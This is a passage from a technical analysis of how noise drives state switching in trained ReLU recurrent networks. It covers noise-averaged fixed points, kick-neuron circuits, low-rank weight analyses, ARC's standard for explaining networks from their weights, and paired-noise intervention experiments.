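The shift shrinks quickly with distance from the threshold. Noise raises the average output by $0.083\sigma$ at one standard deviation above or below the threshold, but by only $0.0004\sigma$ at three. In the generators of Torre and colleagues, every unit is exactly at its threshold at the noise-free fixed point, so leaving out the noise distorts the analysis most at that point.

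Recurrent connections can enlarge the shift. Suppose a unit feeds 0.9 of its output back to itself and receives noise of strength $\sigma$. If we ignore the fluctuations in the feedback, the unit's average output $\bar h$ satisfies $\bar h=\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\bar h+\sigma s)]$. This gives $\bar h$ of about $1.0\sigma$, two and a half times the shift without feedback. Including the fluctuations raises the average further.

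### Networks that need their training noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan showed that training can make a network depend on this shift. In their main task, a network of 100 units received a constant number $x$ and had to output $\sin x$, or in another version $\tanh x$, by the end of 100 steps. They added the noise to the input of the activation function in some networks and to its output in others.

The trained networks were tested at different noise levels. Networks with noise inside the activation function made the smallest errors when the test noise roughly matched the training noise, and did worse without noise. Networks with noise outside the activation function did best without noise. This difference was absent when the training noise was very weak and grew as the training noise increased.

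Removing the noise reduced the variation between runs, as expected, but introduced a systematic error. To find the cause, Eckstein and Srinivasan located each fixed point twice. The first search was the standard one, without noise. The second averaged the activation function's output over 300 noise samples before computing how far the network moves in one step. They multiplied the difference between the two fixed points by the output weights. The result closely followed the network's errors without noise across the whole range of $x$, so the shift in the fixed points accounts for most of the systematic error.

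Networks also performed best with some noise in more complicated tasks. One network of 672 units steered a particle between the corners of a maze, pausing on the way. Another learned six tasks that required responding towards or away from a stimulus, sometimes from memory. A third estimated the position of a moving particle from its speed and heading. In the last two, the best noise level was generally below the training level, because the variation between runs grew with the noise. A feedforward network that computed the sine function also performed best with some noise, so the effect doesn't require recurrence.

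The position of the noise matters because a ReLU unit near its threshold can suppress noise added before the nonlinearity. At $\mu=0$, the unit's output has 34% of the variance of its input. Training for accuracy therefore favours operating near the threshold, where the shift is also largest, and the network learns to compensate for the shift at the training noise level. When noise is added after the ReLU, the unit can't suppress it, so training no longer favours the threshold for this reason.

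A single-unit network supported this explanation. The unit had to hold its activity at a set level, and Eckstein and Srinivasan varied the balance between the two kinds of noise. The levels it could hold most accurately were close to the flat part of the activation function when the inside noise dominated, and further away when the outside noise dominated. The results were similar for tanh, which flattens at both ends. Noise outside the activation function can also move a fixed point if activity decays faster on one side of the point than on the other, but training did not push the networks towards such points.

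Torre and colleagues also place the noise inside the activation function, so the shift applies to their generators. The explanation for why training produces the shift does not carry over directly, because Eckstein and Srinivasan's networks had deterministic targets and became more accurate by reducing their variability, whereas a generator has to be variable. Eckstein and Srinivasan also distinguish the shift from stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a system cross a threshold between conditions. A generator could show both effects, since its noise can move the average activity and trigger switches.

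### The second-order noise term

Torre and colleagues tried to calculate the average effect of the noise by a different route. They first linearised the network around its noise-free path. To first order the noise has no average effect, because positive and negative fluctuations cancel. They concluded that the mechanism must depend on the next term of the expansion, which for a smooth activation function $f$ is

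$$\mathbb E[f(\mu+\sigma s)]\approx f(\mu)+\tfrac12\sigma^2 f''(\mu).$$

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so Torre and colleagues used a heuristic instead. They took half the square of the first-order disturbance for every unit with a negative pre-activation, and zero for all other units. They carried these values forward through the linearised network for 10 steps and averaged the result over 100 runs. The motivation is probably that noise can only raise the output of a silent unit.

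The exact formula for the mean shows that this heuristic is crude. It gives a unit three standard deviations below its threshold the same weight as a unit just below, although noise hardly affects the first. It also leaves out units just above the threshold, although noise raises their average output as much as that of units equally far below.

Torre and colleagues report that the heuristic term appears around when the orbits form in training and grows in proportion to the noise variance. This proportionality comes from squaring a disturbance proportional to $\sigma$, so it can't confirm how the real network responds to noise. For a unit at its threshold, doubling the noise variance doubles the heuristic term but raises the exact shift by only 41%.

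The term may still help to find units to examine, since its largest entries include some of the kick neurons, the few units whose activation starts a switch. The exact formula ranks units better, because its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is $\varphi(\mu/\sigma)$. This derivative is largest for units near their thresholds and, for a given $\sigma$, is equal at equal distances above and below the threshold.

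### Stable states that exist only under noise

Averaging over noise can also change the number of fixed points. Take two ReLU units that excite themselves and inhibit each other:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-2\\-2&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without noise, the more active unit silences the other and then loses 10% of its own activity at each step, so the only fixed point is zero. If each unit receives independent noise of strength $\sigma$ and we replace ReLU with its average output over that noise, the resulting network has two stable fixed points, at about $(0.93\sigma,\,0.01\sigma)$ and $(0.01\sigma,\,0.93\sigma)$, and an unstable one between them at about $(0.27\sigma,\,0.27\sigma)$. In actual runs, fluctuations sometimes bring the active unit close enough to zero for the other to take over, so the network switches at random between the two states.

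A single noise-free fixed point therefore does not rule out noise-driven escape between stable states, because those states may exist only while the noise is on. Torre and colleagues report no search for noise-averaged fixed points, but Eckstein and Srinivasan's method could be used to look for them. Starting the search from states in the slow regions would show whether the averaged network comes to rest there or passes through.

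The averaged network ignores the fluctuations of the hidden state around its mean, which in the two-unit example are at least as large as the distance between the stable points. Chipman and Doiron (2026), in *Dynamic Mean Field Theories for Nonlinear Noise in Recurrent Neuronal Networks*, address this problem in a model of an excitatory and an inhibitory population, with noise inside a quadratic activation function. In this model, the fluctuations are about as large as the firing rates, so linearising around the noise-free fixed point misses much of the model's behaviour.

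Their equations describe the means, variances and covariance of the two rates. To make the equations solvable, they replace the squared noise with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, and assume that the rates are log-normally distributed. The resulting theory predicts how noise shifts fixed points and bifurcations, and is more accurate than linearisation when fluctuations are strong. It requires smooth activation functions, so applying it to the generators would require a smooth approximation to ReLU.

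### Switching approximations and exact searches

Smith and colleagues trained a switching linear approximation alongside an RNN. For each state, an auxiliary network chose a nearby point to linearise around. They penalised chosen points that were not close to fixed points, as well as differences between the approximation and the RNN. On a version of the three-input memory task, the method recovered the eight expected fixed points. The approximation could also run unaided for a whole trial, whereas the usual linearisation had to restart from the RNN's true state at every step. But with zero input, a generator has only one fixed point, so the penalty would push every chosen point towards it, leaving only one linear system.

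Later work has made the search for fixed points exact by exploiting the fact that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Once we know which units are active, the update is linear. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each silent one, and $b$ is a constant input, the only possible fixed point for that pattern is usually

$$h^*=(I-DW)^{-1}Db.$$

The candidate is real if the same units are active at $h^*$. A network of 150 units has about $1.4\times10^{45}$ patterns, far too many to check. The algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues, called SCYFI, makes the search practical:

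1. Choose a pattern at random and calculate its candidate.
2. Find which units would be active at the candidate.
3. If the pattern matches, record a fixed point. Otherwise, use the new pattern to calculate the next candidate.
4. Restart from other random patterns to find more fixed points.

To find a cycle of $k$ steps, the algorithm works with $k$ patterns at once. In test networks with a known fixed point, the number of patterns it had to examine usually grew only polynomially with the number of units. In a network that had about a million possible patterns and was trained on recordings of a cortical neuron, it found a stable cycle of 39 steps that corresponded to the neuron's spiking. However, a search of limited length can miss fixed points, and the strongest results on the algorithm's speed hold only under restrictions on the weights.

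*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) shows that every fixed point can be found when a network's weight matrix has low rank. If the rank is 2, all fixed points lie in a plane, and each unit's ReLU threshold crosses that plane as a line. With 150 units, the lines divide the plane into at most 11,326 regions, each with one pattern of active and inactive units, so a computer can check them all. For any fixed rank $R$, the number of regions grows no faster than $N^R$, where $N$ is the number of units.

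*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle et al., 2025) later extended the piecewise-linear approach beyond fixed points by tracing the surfaces along which activity approaches or leaves a fixed point or cycle. These surfaces form the boundaries between basins of attraction, and their intersections can establish that a network is chaotic. Using fewer ReLU units also reduces the number of patterns. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) simplifies a forecasting model built from such almost-linear networks to a rule with two parameters.

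These exact searches analyse networks without noise, which limits their use for generators. With no bias and no input, $b$ is zero, so every candidate in the formula is also zero. SCYFI would therefore return only the resting state at zero for copies of Torre and colleagues' networks saved during training, unless an eigenvalue is exactly 1.

The searches become informative if a researcher records a short sequence of noise and repeats it indefinitely. The noise is then a known periodic input, and the researcher can find the network's responses with the same period by solving linear equations for each set of patterns. Finding two stable responses to the same noise would show that the starting state can have a lasting effect on the switching. Replaying the noise from a limited number of starting states might miss this effect.

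## Tracing the behaviour to the trained weights

In the generators of Torre and colleagues, switches begin when noise pushes certain units across their ReLU thresholds. The team looked for the units that cross as a switch begins, then examined the weights between them. In the network trained on the two-state HMM, they found six such units, called kick neurons, and two larger populations that integrate noise and drive them.

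### The kick circuit

The kick neurons form two groups of three, one for each direction of switching. In one slow region, all three neurons of a group have strongly negative pre-activations and are silent. In the kick-zone, at the edge of that region, their pre-activations are close to zero, so a small change in the noise can turn them on. The pre-activations become positive during the switch.

Call the groups triplet A and triplet B. Population A is the one that excites triplet A, and population B the one that excites triplet B. The weights that Torre and colleagues display have these signs:

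| Connection | Same side (A to A, B to B) | Opposite side (A to B, B to A) |
|---|---|---|
| Kick neurons to kick neurons | excitation | inhibition |
| Populations to kick neurons | excitation | inhibition |
| Populations to populations | excitation | inhibition |
| Kick neurons to populations | not shown | not shown |

The paper describes the populations as "comprising ~70 neurons", which could mean 70 in all or 70 each. A total of 70 is much more likely. With 70 each, only four of the network's 150 units would be left over, but the team's control experiments used neurons outside the populations. If the total is 70, the circuit includes about half of the units, and the others have no role in it.

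A simple model explains how such populations can accumulate noise. Let $a$ and $b$ be their average activities, $s$ the strength of self-excitation and $c$ the strength of mutual inhibition. While both are active,

$$a_{t+1}=s\,a_t-c\,b_t+\xi_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=s\,b_t-c\,a_t+\eta_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$ are fresh noise. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$a_{t+1}-b_{t+1}=(s+c)(a_t-b_t)+(\xi_t-\eta_t).$$

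With $s=0.5$ and $c=0.45$, the difference loses 5% per step, so it keeps noise for about 20 steps. An isolated population with the same self-excitation would lose half its activity at every step. Noise that reaches both populations equally disappears almost at once, because their sum shrinks to 5% of its previous value at each step.

### One switch from noise to output

Suppose the network is in the slow region where it favours 1, and triplet A starts the switches to 3.

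1. Triplet A is silent. Triplet B, which started the previous switch, is still active.
2. By chance, the noise favours population A for several steps. Self-excitation and the inhibition of population B preserve this advantage.
3. Population A raises the pre-activations of triplet A towards zero, and the hidden state enters the kick-zone. If the noise now turns the other way, triplet A stays silent and the state falls back.
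4. Otherwise triplet A crosses its threshold. Its units excite one another and inhibit triplet B, which makes the change hard to reverse.
5. The hidden state moves quickly to the other slow region. The logit for 3 overtakes the logit for 1, and the draw at the readout then produces mostly 3s.
6. Triplet A remains active until population B gains the advantage and starts the return.

The first and last steps rely on the paper's appendix, which reports that the kick neurons stay positive in the region after the switch. The main text describes them only as strongly negative within slow regions, which suggests a brief pulse. A unit that stays on for the whole dwell also helps hold the network in its new condition.

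Torre and colleagues attribute the change in the logits to movement along the orbit, but they don't trace it through the readout weights of particular units. They also don't explain what ends population A's advantage after the switch. The displayed connections all reinforce whichever population is more active, since each population supports itself and suppresses the other. The two-unit network with stable states that exist only under noise has connections with the same signs, so these signs are as compatible with noise-driven escape as with an excitable cycle.

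The weights from the kick neurons back to the populations could help decide between the two mechanisms. If triplet A inhibits population A or excites population B, each switch prepares the next one, and the dwell times should be fairly regular. If triplet A excites population A, the network switches only when noise overturns the existing balance, and the dwell times should be closer to geometric, as the HMM requires. Torre and colleagues favour self-induced stochastic resonance, with the populations as the slow part and the kick neurons as the fast part. They point out that kick-neuron activity rises sharply before a switch and that the two sides alternate, although two groups that inhibit each other would alternate under either mechanism.

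### How the choice of units affects the evidence

A circuit of six units is easy to find by accident in a network of 150. Six units have 30 weights between them, excluding self-connections, so random signs fit the kick-neuron pattern about once in a billion tries. But there are about 143 billion ways to pick two groups of three from the 150 units, so a matrix of random weights would contain roughly 130 circuits that fit the pattern perfectly.

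Torre and colleagues avoided this trap by choosing the kick neurons from their activity and examining the weights afterwards. But the weights are not independent of the activity. Units that are silent whenever another group is active will tend to receive inhibition from that group, so part of the weight pattern follows from the selection. The activity profile may not be distinctive either, because any unit that is silent in one slow region and active in the other has to cross its threshold between them, and many units may do so. The paper gives no numerical criterion for a kick neuron and doesn't explain why each group has exactly three.

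The heuristic second-order noise term gives only weak confirmation, because it excludes units above threshold, and being below threshold is also part of the profile used to find the kick neurons. The main text calls the kick neurons the noise term's dominant entries, which is a stronger claim than the appendix makes.

How the team identified the two populations matters even more, because sorting the other 144 units by their weights to the kick neurons would guarantee the match between populations and triplets. With random weights, an average of 36 units would excite triplet A and inhibit triplet B, and another 36 would do the opposite. The total of 72 is close to the number reported, so the size of the populations is no evidence of learned structure. The excitation within the populations and inhibition between them are more convincing evidence, because sorting would not produce them.

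The networks began with random weights between about $-0.08$ and $0.08$, and Torre and colleagues display only the final weights. Subtracting the starting weights would show how much of the pattern training produced. A large weight in a plot may also only reflect the arbitrary scale of a unit, because doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling does not change the signs of the weights. Rescaling the units so that they all receive the same amount of input noise would make the sizes of the weights comparable.

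### The same signs in other networks

Torre and colleagues report the same arrangement in one network for each of the four chains, again with two groups of three kick neurons. The longer chains also produced only two slow regions, so a two-sided circuit is enough for them.

The network trained on the fully connected HMM has three groups of kick neurons, and each of the three planes that contain its orbits involves two of these groups. Each group consists of the same neurons across planes, but Torre and colleagues identified the noise-integrating populations separately for each plane, so a neuron can belong to different populations in different planes. They interpret the result as three instances of one reusable circuit, but these instances are not separate pieces of the network.

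They also report that the three kick groups together show the same organisation at a higher level, with excitation inside each group and inhibition between groups. This adds nothing to the pairwise results, because the three pairs already include these weights.

Three slow regions allow six directed switches, but there are only three kick groups, so each group probably corresponds to a region rather than to a particular switch. In the two-state network, a group corresponds to both, because there is only one way into each region. With three regions, the noise has to determine which group becomes active as well as when. The paper shows no circuit for the ring-shaped HMM.

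It is also unclear how much the circuit varies between networks trained on the same HMM. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares networks trained on the same task, using 3,400 plain RNNs and four tasks. Its measure of the distance between two weight matrices ignores the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. Comparing the HMM-trained networks would also require allowing for the rescaling of ReLU units. Torre and colleagues trained three networks for each of these HMMs, which is enough for a first check.

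### The circuit as a low-rank matrix

In *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) studied networks whose weights are the sum of a random part and a simple low-dimensional structure. They showed that the geometry of this structure determines low-dimensional dynamics, so a researcher can infer the dynamics directly from the weights without starting from individual neurons. The range of possible dynamics grows quickly as the structure gains dimensions.

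The kick circuit has a very simple description in these terms. Let $v$ be a vector with a positive entry for each unit on side A and a negative entry for each unit on side B. The matrix

$$W_{\text{circuit}}=g\,vv^{\top},\qquad g>0,$$

has rank one, because every column is a multiple of $v$. Its entry $g\,v_iv_j$ is positive if units $i$ and $j$ are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. This reproduces all the signs in the table. The kick neurons and the populations might then be parts of a single pattern, with the kick neurons distinguished mainly by their thresholds and by how strongly they take part.

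But a rank-one matrix cannot be the whole mechanism. It has at most one non-zero eigenvalue, which is real, and switching some ReLU units off does not change this. Torre and colleagues report that complex eigenvalues, a sign of rotation, appear in the Jacobian around the time the orbits form. At least one more component must produce them, but we can't identify it from the signs in the table. The connections from the kick neurons back to the populations are an obvious candidate.

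The simplest way to find further components is singular value decomposition, which writes $W$ as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size, but size is a poor guide to importance. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, applied the decomposition to noisy tanh networks of 100 units. One network had to judge the average of one of two signals, with the context determining which was relevant. It needed 88 components to come within four times its original error. With 60 components it handled two of the conditions correctly, but adding the 61st sent the activity to the same end point in both. That component changed the dynamics only near the start of the trial, where a small deflection was enough to determine the outcome.

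### Ranking weights by their effect on the dynamics

Krause and colleagues, who include Mante, ranked directions by how much the network's next step changes without them. Removing a unit vector $a$ from the output side of the weight matrix gives

$$\hat W=W-a(a^{\top}W).$$

If $r$ is the vector of unit outputs at some point on a trajectory, the change in the next step is proportional to $|a^{\top}Wr|$. The change is largest when $a$ points along $Wr$, the recurrent input at that point, and zero when $a$ is perpendicular to $Wr$. Krause and colleagues collected the $Wr$ directions from more than 100 points, weighted each by its effect, and extracted the main directions of the set. This amounts to a principal component analysis of the recurrent input without subtracting the mean.

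Fifteen of these "operative dimensions" were enough for the context task, and 29 for networks that generated sine waves. These dimensions reproduced the networks' trajectories as well as their outputs. In the context task, dimensions found in one context worked poorly in the other, but those found for one choice also worked well for the other choice. This organisation was not visible in the raw weight matrix or in the contributions of individual units.

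The method's results depend on which points are sampled. Krause and colleagues took theirs from average trajectories and warn that an average may pass through places that no single trial visits. This would almost certainly happen with a generator, because averaging erases the switches. The points would have to come from single noisy runs, and enough of them would have to lie in the brief kick-zones, where a weak input may have a large effect on the timing. A good test of the reduced network would be to compare its distribution of dwell times with that of the original. Torre and colleagues cite the method but report no operative dimensions for their generators. Applying it separately to the three planes of the fully connected network could show whether the three supposed circuits use different parts of the weight matrix.

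### Are single neurons the right parts?

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, give a reason not to discard small components too quickly. They trained agents to stop at a reward zone on a simulated track. On some trials there was no cue, so the agent had to estimate its position from its speed. With only the five largest components of the recurrent weights, agents earned more than 75% of the rewards, but they needed at least 224 components to earn more than 99%. When the typical speed was halved, agents with even 128 components earned no rewards on trials without cues. The smaller components corrected errors that the two largest produced whenever the speed changed.

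Something similar could happen in a generator. A few components might preserve the two slow regions and the passage between them, while many small ones set the switching rate. Rates that depend exponentially on a barrier are very sensitive to small errors, so a reduced network could reproduce the orbit convincingly but have the wrong dwell times.

Hawes and Nolan's results on individual neurons both support and complicate the idea of kick neurons. Fewer than 2% of the neurons were enough to shift the agent's stopping place predictably, so a few units can have a large effect even when a network's activity is widely distributed. But these neurons were selected for their effect on behaviour, and larger groups were needed when neurons were chosen by their contribution to the leading principal components. Neurons with similar activity also often had very different effects. The kick neurons of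 one triplet may likewise differ despite their similar pre-activation profiles.

The activation function affects how visible a mechanism is at the level of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether two tasks in one network could be disrupted separately. They tried separating the tasks by neuron, then by subspace after rotating the coordinates, and finally by subspace after a more general linear transformation. Their index of separation rises when removing one part harms one task and spares the other:

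| Activation function | Groups of neurons | Subspaces after rotation | Subspaces after a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, so networks like those of Torre and colleagues are good candidates for an explanation in terms of neurons. A generator trained with tanh might switch in the same way without having identifiable kick neurons. However, Saha and colleagues separated two unrelated tasks, and the parts of a single switching mechanism may be harder to separate.

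*Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) shows mathematically that some features of the weights can be invisible in the activity of single neurons and still strongly shape the activity of the population. A search that begins with the profiles of single units could therefore miss them.

### Predicting the switching rate from the weights

The generator with 150 units and 100 inputs has 37,950 parameters, made up of 22,500 recurrent weights, 15,000 input weights and 450 readout weights. The kick circuit summarises the signs of some recurrent weights. How much more an explanation should include depends on its purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has proposed an unusually demanding standard.

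ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small trained networks for testing methods of explanation. Its RNNs closely resemble the generators. They use ReLU without bias terms, and the ones ARC analysed take Gaussian random numbers as input. They are trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network ARC considers more or less fully understood has four units and 32 parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the generator has.

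For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its average performance by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. In the smallest case, the network has two units and ten parameters, and its inputs are sequences of two numbers. Such a network is linear within each of several regions of its input space. ARC worked out the slopes in each region and found that errors could occur only where two slopes differed by about one part in 2,000. This predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate from examples would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

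Attempts to explain a network with 16 units and 432 parameters in this way have not yet fully succeeded. ARC found that two of its units together track the largest number seen so far, and that three others compute related quantities. Most of the remaining 11 units have denser connections, and ARC could not use its partial explanation to produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy, which is 95.3%. A commenter on ARC's post reported that removing almost any unit sharply reduced the accuracy. The kick circuit is a similarly partial explanation of a network with almost 90 times as many parameters.

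Under ARC's practical test, an estimate should have an average squared error no larger than random sampling would give for the same amount of computation. For a generator, the natural quantity to estimate is the switching rate. If the rate is $p=0.05$ per step and switches occur independently, counting them over $T$ steps gives an estimate with variance $p(1-p)/T$. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the rate therefore requires about 190,000 steps. At roughly 38,000 multiplications per step, that is about seven billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. An explanation would have to yield an equally accurate estimate with no more computation.

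The kick circuit doesn't yet give a numerical prediction of the crossing rate. A first attempt might treat the pre-activation of a triplet in the slow region as Gaussian, with a mean that lies a distance $m$ below the threshold and a standard deviation $d$, both calculated from the weights. If every step were independent, the chance of crossing the threshold at each step would be $\Phi(-m/d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This chance is 5% when $m/d$ is 1.64 and 6.7% when it is 1.5, so even a small error in $m/d$ would change the predicted rate by a third. A realistic calculation would also have to include the memory of the noise-integrating populations and the chance that the state falls back after a crossing.

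One correct prediction of the switching rate would prove little, because training pushes every successful two-state network towards 0.05, and anyone who knows that target could guess the rate without looking at the weights. For its own networks, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the altered copies. Doing this to a generator would produce copies with different switching rates, and an explanation would have to predict those differences.

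ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that people need not be able to understand such an explanation. It could be as large as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it to calculate the answer. Torre and colleagues want hypotheses that neuroscientists can understand and test, so the kick circuit could be useful to them even if it never predicts a rate precisely.

A calculation based on the weights would help most with rare events. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, reports that methods using a network's internal structure can estimate small probabilities better than simple sampling can. In the two-state HMM, only about one dwell in 28,500 lasts longer than 200 steps. A simulation would need about 570,000 steps on average to produce one such dwell, and many times that to measure how often they occur.

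## Experiments that silence neurons or change the noise

The weights suggest that the kick neurons start each switch. Torre and colleagues tested this by silencing those neurons, doubling their activity, and silencing or doubling the noise that drives them. They also replaced some of the noise with fresh draws and varied its strength. These experiments need a careful comparison because an altered run of a random system can differ from a normal one by chance alone.

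### Replaying the same noise

Suppose a network switches with probability 0.05 at each step. The chance that it does not switch at all in 60 steps is

$$0.95^{60}\approx 0.046.$$

A researcher who silences some neurons may see no switch in 60 steps, but the intact network also goes 60 steps without a switch in about one run in 22. An intervention that halves the switching rate would leave 22% of 60-step runs without a switch. Even ten 60-step runs without a switch are compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of 0.5% per step, or an average of one switch in 200 steps. To show that certain neurons are necessary for switching, a researcher therefore has to compare rates over many runs.

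Giving both networks the same noise makes the comparison more precise. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, discuss this method for simulations of epidemics. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the number of switches in a run of the intact network, $s'$ the same quantity for the altered one, and $r$ the correlation between the two counts in a pair. Over $M$ pairs of runs, the average difference has variance

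$$\frac{s^2+s'^2-2r\,s\,s'}{M}.$$

The correlation is zero for independent runs. Shared noise usually makes it positive, because a burst of noise that triggers a switch in one network tends to trigger one in the other. In 60 steps, the number of switches has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.85. If the altered network has the same variance, 570 pairs of independent runs would be needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1 switches. With a correlation of 0.9 between partners, 57 pairs would be enough.

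The size of the gain depends on that correlation, and if the correlation were negative, pairing would increase the variance. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared tax policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy, using 22 shared random seeds. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

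Pairing doesn't reduce the variance if the altered network never switches, because its switch count is always zero and can't correlate with the other network's count. Pairing helps most in control experiments, which aim to show that a change had almost no effect on the switching rate.

Reusing a random seed does not guarantee that two runs receive matching noise. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a simulated placebo vaccine, which should change nothing. If the program draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person, every later event receives a different number than it would have without the vaccine. The generators avoid this problem because they use a fixed amount of noise at each step, whatever state they are in. But a researcher who removes part of the noise should multiply it by zero instead of skipping the draws. With a factor of 1 instead, the altered program should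 reproduce the intact run exactly.

Both runs can also use the same random numbers to select symbols. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this with several language models and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on standard benchmarks. Sharing the numbers changed which outputs formed a pair, but not how often each model produced a given output.

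Comparing two runs with the same noise measures a different effect from comparing switching rates. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an intervention, which changes the distribution of outputs, from a counterfactual, which is what one particular output would have been after the change. By replaying the sampling noise, Ravfogel and colleagues found that edits aimed at one attribute, such as gender, also altered unrelated text. They also point out that every intervention can have the same effect on two models whose counterfactuals differ. A pair of runs can show that a change prevented a particular switch, but how well a network imitates an HMM depends on the distribution of its switches. An altered network could switch at different times from the original and still imitate the HMM equally well.

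### Silencing and doubling the kick neurons

Torre and colleagues started the two-state network from states in each of its two slow regions and ran it for 60 steps, with and without each change, using identical noise. They multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise drive from the associated noise-integrating population by a factor $\mu$:

- At $\mu=0$, the activity stayed in the slow region where it began. Silencing the kick neurons and removing their noise drive had the same effect.
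- At $\mu=2$, the activity still crossed to the other slow region but overshot it. Again, both versions of the change had similar effects.
- When they manipulated neurons outside the noise-integrating populations, the network went on switching.

The first result is unlikely to be due to luck. Even if there was only one run from each region, an unaffected network would have about a 0.2% chance of failing to switch in both runs. But a network that switched at half the normal rate would fail to switch in both about 5% of the time, so two runs would be weak evidence that switching had stopped completely. Torre and colleagues do not give switching rates for the altered networks, which would settle this.

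Torre and colleagues conclude that noise-driven activation of the kick neurons is required to start a switch, but the experiment supports the broader claim that the network needs these neurons to complete a switch. The neurons stay active in the slow region after the switch, so silencing them throughout the run could also prevent the network from settling there. Silencing them for only a few steps, just before or just after a switch, would separate the two roles.

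Doubling the kick neurons' activity cannot show whether they are sufficient to start a switch. Their output is zero before a switch, so doubling it has no effect until they become active, which fits the reported overshoot. A proper test would be to add a short pulse of activity to these neurons while the network is in a slow region.

In the proposed circuit, if triplet A starts the switches from 1 to 3, the opposite triplet, B, is active beforehand and inhibits triplet A. Silencing triplet B should therefore make the switch come sooner, unless its other connections counteract this. An earlier switch would be strong evidence for the circuit, because general damage to the network would be unlikely to speed up switching in one direction.

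Noise makes a ReLU unit's output fluctuate and also raises its average. Removing the noise drive from a population therefore weakens the average signal it sends to the kick neurons, which might then stay too far below threshold for any remaining noise to activate them. A researcher could separate the two effects by replacing the population's output with its average value under noise. If the network still failed to switch, the fluctuations would be essential.

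### One network and a loose control

Torre and colleagues ran these experiments on only one network, trained on the two-state HMM. They repeated their analyses of the zones and the weights for other HMMs, but not the experiments. Repeating the experiments on networks trained from other random seeds would show whether each of them depends on so few neurons. Testing the network trained on the fully connected HMM would be especially useful. Silencing one of its three kick groups should block entry to one slow region and leave the other switches possible.

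The controls could also be more demanding. Torre and colleagues describe them only as neurons outside the noise-integrating populations. If those populations contain about 70 units, then about 74 others are neither in those populations nor kick neurons, and many of these may have little influence. Finding that the controls can be changed safely therefore does not show that the kick neurons are special.

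A fairer comparison would be to silence other groups of three neurons that are about as active as the kick neurons and have outgoing weights of similar size. There are 487,344 ways to choose three from the 144 remaining units, and silencing a random sample of a thousand would show how often such a group stops the switching. If many did, the network would be easy to disrupt, and the kick neurons would be only one of its weak points.

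### What the eigenvalue counts add

When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, the Jacobian lost its "critical" pairs of eigenvalues, which they associate with the orbit. They take this loss as a sign that the orbit has collapsed and the network has returned to a regime with a single fixed point. Doubling the activity did not change the number of pairs.

However, the Jacobian depends on which units are active, so the number of unstable directions depends on the network's state. This number could fall simply because a network trapped in a slow region never reaches the kick-zones, where the intact network has most of its unstable directions. This must be the explanation if the researcher removes only input noise, because the recurrent weights do not change. Calculating the altered network's Jacobian at the states the intact network visits would show whether silencing neurons also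 changes the dynamics there.

The phrase "single fixed-point regime" could also mislead, because the intact network already has a single fixed point when all the noise is off. When only part of the noise is removed, the activity stays in a slow region that the remaining noise helps sustain.

### Runs with partly different noise

The resampling test changes the noise but not the network. Thirty runs from the same state spread apart if they started in a slow region and stayed together if they started in a transition. Torre and colleagues confirmed this for one network on each of the four chains. They measured the spread at each step by the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the total variance across all units, and by the average distance from the mean path. This result therefore has a broader basis than the results of the interventions.

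For partial resampling, the way of mixing the noise matters. If $x$ is the original noise and $z$ is fresh noise, a simple average has only half the variance of either. The mixture

$$x'=\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,x+\sqrt{\gamma}\,z$$

keeps the variance constant for every resampling fraction $\gamma$. Torre and colleagues used $\gamma=0$, $0.5$ and $1$ but did not print their mixing formula. The comparison between the two extremes does not depend on it.

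The same runs could show how regular the switching is. If a two-state network switches with the constant probability of its HMM, about 11 of the 30 independent runs should not have switched yet after 20 steps, and one or two after 60. In a nearly regular network, the first switches would happen at about the same time, because all 30 runs start at the same point in the cycle. Torre and colleagues measured how far the runs spread but not when each one switched.

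The transitions are also stable for only a limited time. A run that starts in a transition reaches the next slow region within a few steps and should then stay there for about 20 steps on average. Over a longer period, runs with different noise would switch back at different times and spread apart like the other runs.

### Multiplying the noise multiplies everything

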